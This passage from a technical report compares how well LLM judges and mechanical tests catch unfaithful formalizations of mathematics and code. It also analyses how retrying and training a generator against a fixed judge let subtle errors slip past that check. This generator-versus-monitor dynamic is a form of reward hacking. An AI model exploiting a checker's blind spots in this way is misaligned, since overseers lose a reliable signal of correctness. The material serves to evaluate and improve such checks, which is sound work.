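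The author still has to judge whether the controlled sentence expresses what she wants. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people who described in their own words how objects should be arranged often left out part of what they intended. An author who asks in controlled English for "a number at least as large as every element" will get candidate A, which is a faithful translation even if it isn't what she wants.

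## How the gap between generator and checker changes the result

A check that ends in a model's judgment gets worse when that model is weaker, but the procedure around the judge can partly compensate. Amster and colleagues measured how much by running claimcheck, their back-translation tool, with four judge models.

### One procedure with four judges

The scores are macro recall, which averages the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of unfaithful pairs rejected. A judge that accepts everything or flips a coin scores 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the back-translations used for the table below. In this version of claimcheck, which is not its best, the judge saw both the formalization and the back-translation.

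In the table, "single call" is a direct judge given only the question, and "list" is the same judge also given claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common errors.

| Judge | Lean, single call | Lean, list | Lean, back-translation | Dafny, single call | Dafny, list | Dafny, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
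| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

On Lean, DeepSeek did little better than chance in a single call, and back-translation raised its score by 27.5 points. Gemini started at 94.6 and gained 0.6 points. On Dafny, the list accounted for most of DeepSeek's improvement, and back-translation added only one more point.

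The results for Isabelle and Rocq follow the same pattern. Across all four judges and languages, back-translation added 9 to 27 points where the judge with the list scored below 76, and less than 4 points where it scored above 80. The likely reason is that a judge that reads formal statements badly can rely on Haiku's back-translation instead, which a judge that already reads Lean well doesn't need.

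Back-translation narrowed the gap between the best and worst judges on Lean from 40 points to 13. But the average of the two error rates was still 17.8% for DeepSeek with back-translation, almost four times Gemini's 4.8%.

Macro recall combines the false acceptance and false rejection rates, so it gives only an upper limit on false acceptance. DeepSeek's two rates add up to 35.6 percentage points, so it may have accepted anywhere from 0% to 35.6% of the unfaithful pairs. If 10% of formalizations are unfaithful, up to 3.8% of the formalizations DeepSeek accepts would be unfaithful. The corresponding limit for Gemini is 1.1%.

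DeepSeek V4 Pro is not a small model, and its low scores partly reflect that Amster and colleagues had to turn off its reasoning mode, which was incompatible with the output format they required. Some of its gain may also come from Haiku, which back-translated the formal statement for it. Haiku's back-translations seem to have been good enough even for Gemini, the strongest judge. When Gemini wrote its own in an additional run, none of its scores rose, and none fell by more than 1.1 points.

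This experiment varies the judge but not the generator. People wrote the original statements, and most of the errors come from fixed rules, such as negating a theorem. The results therefore show how well different judges catch a given set of mostly simple errors, but not what happens when a generator makes mistakes that its judge would also make.

### Five models that check their own work

Liu and colleagues also varied the generator's strength. They ran Monty, their tool for Java assertions, with five base models on 96 requirements from their main set. In each run, the same model wrote and scored the five candidate assertions.

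| Base model | At least one candidate correct | First attempt correct | Assertions returned | Returned assertions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 78 | 72 | 81 | 9 (11.1%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 87 | 72 | 91 | 10 (11.0%) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 90 | 74 | 93 | 6 (6.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 85 | 91 | 4 (4.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 87 | 95 | 7 (7.4%) |

Qwen2.5-Coder's first attempt was wrong for 24 requirements and Opus's for nine. After filtering, Monty returned nine wrong assertions with Qwen2.5-Coder and seven with Opus. The weaker model's number of wrong answers was then close to Opus's, but Monty returned nothing for 15 requirements with Qwen2.5-Coder and for only one with Opus.

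The requirements for which no candidate was correct are the best test of the filter, because the only right response was to return nothing. Opus had seven of these, and since Monty abstained only once in that run, it must have returned a wrong assertion for at least six. Qwen2.5-Coder had 18, and Monty returned a wrong assertion for at most nine. This difference would fit with a stronger model's mistakes looking more plausible. But Monty returned a wrong assertion for at most four of GPT-5.5's eight such requirements, so the pattern does not hold for every strong model. The numbers are also small, and the judge changed along with the generator, so a more lenient judge could also explain the difference.

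On the 66 requirements that deliberately misdescribe the code, Monty's filtering with Qwen2.5-Coder, the smallest of the five models, left fewer correct assertions than the first attempts had contained. The conformance score was the main problem, because it let through only 32.1% of the correct candidates when Qwen was the judge, compared with 97.6% when gpt-oss-120B was.

Only 18.6% of the candidates that passed Qwen's check were correct, compared with 16.7% of its unchecked first attempts. Passing the check was therefore almost no evidence of faithfulness, although the same tool and model had worked well on ordinary requirements. A weak checker can perform well on average even if its verdicts are nearly uninformative for some group of cases.

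### Strong and weak checkers on the same statements

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tested several checkers on the same labelled Lean statements. One was FormalAlign, a small scorer that Lu and colleagues trained for this task. The paper also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as direct judges, each checking either one pair or 16 pairs per call, and ran the LeanScorer method from *Mathesis* on GPT-5.5. Mei and Douglas's own method combines a direct judgment, a back-translation check and two mechanical tests, and rejects a statement if it fails any of them.

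The rates below are calculated from the published counts. The first set of statements comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the second is ProofNet, an expert-made benchmark whose errors are unintentional.

| Checker | First set: unfaithful accepted | First set: faithful rejected | ProofNet: unfaithful accepted | ProofNet: faithful rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 2.8% | 38.4% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
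| LeanScorer with GPT-5.5 | 6.6% | 31.4% | 8.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4% | 11.4% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 16 pairs at once | 12.3% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 3.3% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 16 pairs at once | 39.6% | 8.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| FormalAlign | 46.2% | 63.3% | 7.8% | 97.5% |

FormalAlign did worse than chance in both sets, accepting a larger share of the unfaithful statements than of the faithful ones. If 10% of formalizations were unfaithful and it made errors at the rates in the first set, about 12% of the formalizations it accepted would be unfaithful, so a user would be better off without it. In Lu and colleagues' own test, on competition problems with planted errors, it had accepted most of the faithful statements and very few of the altered ones. Mei and Douglas used only its certainty score, with a threshold of 0.3, so the two tests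 are not identical. Even so, the weak checker's good results on easy planted errors did not carry over to harder material.

The two large models differ mainly in how readily they accept statements. Their macro recall on ProofNet is similar, at 89.6 for GPT-5.5 and 88.9 for Opus, but Opus accepted 21.6% of the unfaithful statements and GPT-5.5 accepted 12.7%. Claimcheck's four judges could differ in the same way without their scores showing it.

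Judging 16 pairs in one call made both models miss more errors. For Opus, the false acceptance rate on the first set rose from 22.6% to 39.6%. A checker's strength therefore depends on the number of pairs per call as well as on the model. Anyone who batches statements to save money should remeasure the error rates.

With LeanScorer's more detailed procedure, GPT-5.5 accepted fewer unfaithful statements than it did when judging directly, but it rejected two to four times as many faithful ones. This agrees with claimcheck's results for Gemini, which was already a good judge and gained little overall from a longer procedure.

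The labels add some uncertainty. Mei and Douglas had experts review the statements that their method rejected but that Zhang and colleagues' data marked as correct. The experts judged 35 of these rejections false alarms, and found 18 faulty translations and 43 faults in the source texts. The source faults are useful discoveries, but they don't show that the translations were wrong, because a formalization can be faithful to a false theorem.

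### An error that every judge accepted

Mei and Douglas also describe an error that no model in their comparison caught. The source text numbers the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant of the complex plane by increasing *absolute value*, but the Lean statement assumed a complete list of these zeros with increasing *real part*.

No such list exists, because some zeros in the first quadrant have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, so the theorem is vacuous. Every model judge and FormalAlign accepted the theorem, and its proof compiled.

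A mechanical test exposed the mistake. It replaced the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and ran the same proof again. The proof still compiled, so it had never depended on the conclusion, which usually means that the assumptions contradict each other. The test needs very little mathematical ability, but it needs a finished proof, which in this project came from an AI agent. A stronger agent can help because it proves more statements, and the test doesn't require trusting the agent.

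The other mechanical test evaluates a formula at sample points and compares its two sides. Mei and Douglas acknowledge that it can miss a domain that is too small or an exceptional point that the statement should exclude. The test also checks whether a formula is true rather than whether it matches the source text, which is why it found so many faults in the sources.

### The errors that better generators leave

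If crude mistakes disappear first as generators get stronger, the judge's false acceptance rate can rise even though fewer unfaithful formalizations get through. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 formalizations from a generator are unfaithful, half with crude errors and half with subtle ones. If the judge accepts 5% of the crude half and 55% of the subtle half, it accepts 30 of the 100, a false acceptance rate of 30%. If the next generator makes as many subtle errors but no crude ones, only 50 of every 1,000 formalizations are unfaithful. The same judge accepts an average of 27.5 of them, a rate of 55%.

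Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this account. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged formalizations from the researchers' own GPT-5.2 agent and from Aristotle, Harmonic's more accurate system.

| | GPT-5.2 agent | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling formalizations that were unfaithful | about 30% | 11% |
| Unfaithful formalizations that both judges accepted | about 9% | 33% |
| Accepted formalizations that were unfaithful | about 4.6% | 4.3% |

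Aristotle made far fewer errors than the agent built on GPT-5.2, but the judges missed a larger share of Aristotle's errors, so a formalization that passed was about as likely to be unfaithful from either system. GPT-5.2 was also one of the judges, and sharing a model with the agent should, if anything, have made it miss more of the agent's errors.

The evidence is thin, though. The 33% comes from two errors out of six, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The figures for the agent are estimates from a sample. A convincing test would need a few hundred unfaithful formalizations of the same source texts from each of several generators, labelled by people and checked by one fixed judge.

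Some apparent errors that a strong generator produces and a good judge accepts may not be errors. Mei and Douglas's method accepted three statements from the first set that were labelled incorrect in the data. On review, the experts attributed all three disagreements to ambiguous source texts or wrong labels, and would have marked two of the statements correct. As real errors become rarer, mislabelled statements make up a larger share of the apparent errors, which can make a judge's false acceptance rate seem to rise when it has not.

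*FaithformBench* varies the generator over a wider range, but it tests whether a formalization can be proved instead of asking a judge whether it is faithful. The benchmark takes 12,784 valid steps from mathematical arguments and alters each to make it false. If the formalization of a false step is provable, the generator has silently corrected the mistake. Eight generators formalized the steps, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or refute the formalizations.

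Four of the generators were small models trained specifically for formalization. Of these, Goedel was the best at keeping valid steps true, but it also produced the largest number of provable versions of false steps on the three harder problem sets. The other four were large general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all of them silently corrected false steps less often than the specialized models did. A more capable generator's unfaithful output is therefore not always more likely to pass a proof-based check. The generator's training seems to matter too.

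In one example, the source step contained a false claim about a solution x to 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, another of the specialised models, formalized x as a natural number, although it had used a real number for the original, valid step. No natural number solves the equation, so the false claim became vacuously true.

A weak prover can miss errors in this benchmark, but it won't flag faithful formalizations as unfaithful, because Lean's kernel confirms every proof it finds. The measured rate of unfaithfulness is therefore a lower bound, provided that the altered steps are false. Three models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective, and people who labelled a sample of 219 agreed with one of those models in 95.9% of cases. A model judge gives no such bound, because it can both miss errors and flag faithful formalizations.

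### Repeated attempts against a fixed judge

Many systems let the generator try again when the judge rejects a formalization. As with Herald's 128 attempts, this gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. If a text is beyond the generator and each wrong attempt passes with an independent probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Suppose a generator formalizes a collection of 1,000 texts, always faithfully for 900 of them and never for the other 100. The judge accepts 90% of faithful formalizations and 10% of unfaithful ones, and the system keeps the first attempt the judge accepts.

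| Attempts allowed | Texts with an accepted formalization | Share of those that are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 910 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 941 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 988 | 8.9% |

With twenty attempts, the judge reduces the share of unfaithful formalizations only from 10% to 8.9%, so the check is now almost useless. To keep the chance of accepting an unfaithful formalization of a hard text at 10% over twenty attempts, the judge would have to accept only about 0.5% of the unfaithful ones.

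The loss is smaller when the generator repeats its mistakes and the judge repeats its verdicts. If both always did so, extra attempts on a hard text would make no difference. But a consistent judge alone does not prevent the loss, because the generator can still vary the mistake or its wording.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared a judge's verdicts with those of Lean experts on formalizations of miniF2F's olympiad-level problems. It tested two specialised generators, Herald's and Kimina's, with one attempt per problem and with up to 128. The judge used *Herald*'s back-translation method, with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the English texts. The table gives the percentage of test problems with a formalization that the judge or the experts considered correct.

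| | Herald | Kimina |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, according to the judge | 49.6 | 58.6 |
| One attempt, according to experts | 55.3 | 88.1 |
| Up to 128 attempts, according to the judge | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| Up to 128 attempts, according to experts | 62.7 | 90.6 |

The judge was strict when each generator had one attempt. Experts approved 88.1% of Kimina's formalizations and the judge only 58.6%, so it must have rejected at least a third of the faithful ones. Yet with 128 attempts, the same judge approved a formalization for almost every problem. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge is more conservative with one sample and more likely to hallucinate as the number of samples grows. A simpler explanation is that the judge was equally strict in both cases but had many more chances to accept something with 128 attempts.

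With 128 attempts, the experts reviewed only the first formalization that compiled, which may not be the one the judge accepted, so the difference between 97.5% and 62.7% is not a false acceptance rate. Some problems they marked as failures may have had a faithful formalization later in the sample. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, is also larger than either generator, so the experiment is about repeated attempts rather than a weak judge.

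A firmer result is that the judge's score stopped distinguishing good generators from bad ones. After 128 attempts, the judge rated Herald and Kimina within one percentage point of each other, whereas the experts put them 28 points apart. The judge also missed a change in problem difficulty. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the original competition wording, including the choices in multiple-choice questions, the experts' figure for Kimina on the test problems fell from 90.6% to 75.4%, while the judge's stayed at 98.4%.

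Retrying can also weaken a check that performed well on single attempts. In Mei and Douglas's project, an agent fixes the simpler errors in a rejected statement and resubmits it to the same checks. They argue that edits by a separate auditing agent do not reduce reliability, because every edited statement must pass those checks. But their experiments measured error rates from one pass over each statement, and a second pass gives an unfaithful statement another chance to be accepted. The loss in reliability may be small, since repairs that respond to a specific complaint should do better than fresh guesses. Their project records every correction, so they could measure the loss by having people review accepted statements grouped by number of attempts.

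### Training a generator against a judge

Training on a judge's verdicts is also a form of selection, but its effects carry over to later texts. To see how the judge's error rate can change, suppose a generator makes two kinds of error, crude and subtle. After each round of training, it produces each kind of formalization in the proportion found among those the judge accepted in the previous round.

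| Formalization | Share before training | Judge accepts | Share after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90% | 90% | 98.6% |
| Crude error | 9% | 5% | almost 0% |
| Subtle error | 1% | 95% | 1.4% |

Training reduces the share of unfaithful formalizations from 10% to 1.4%, but the judge then accepts 95% of those that remain, up from 14% before training. Among the formalizations it accepts, the unfaithful share falls only from 1.7% to 1.5%. The generator has learned to avoid the errors the judge catches, so checking its output with the same judge adds almost nothing.

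In this example, the judge accepts subtle errors slightly more often than faithful statements. Judges sometimes reject a faithful statement because it spells out details that the source text leaves unstated, so an incorrect statement that omits them could be accepted more often. If training continued for fifty rounds, subtle errors would grow to about 14% of the output, more than the generator's original share of errors, while the scores the judge gives would keep improving. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also favour whatever the judge accepts most often.

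The single-attempt results from Ospanov and colleagues show how far a judge's verdicts can differ from human review even before a generator is trained against it. Used as a reward, their judge would have rejected at least a third of Kimina's faithful formalizations, and training on that reward could push a generator to change statements that were already right.

*FaithformBench* suggests, on indirect evidence, that specialised generators silently correct false steps because their training rewards correct Lean proofs. Goedel's results fit this explanation, since it was the best of the four specialised models at producing provable statements from both valid and false steps. On the harder sets, Goedel's share of provable formalizations was 9 to 11 percentage points higher when the mistakes were simpler ones made by fixed rules, such as a changed number, than when a model wrote them. The paper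 suggests that the generator could notice and correct the simpler mistakes more easily. But the four models differ in more than their rewards, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

A reward based on proof may remain more reliable where a trusted formalization already exists. Zou and colleagues built their checker for hardware assertions to help train a model, and its acceptances were very reliable. But that checker had a reference assertion to compare with, whereas a judge of faithfulness has only the source text. To find out how training the generator affects such a judge's accuracy, researchers would need to label samples of the generator's output before and after training and report both of the judge's error rates each time.
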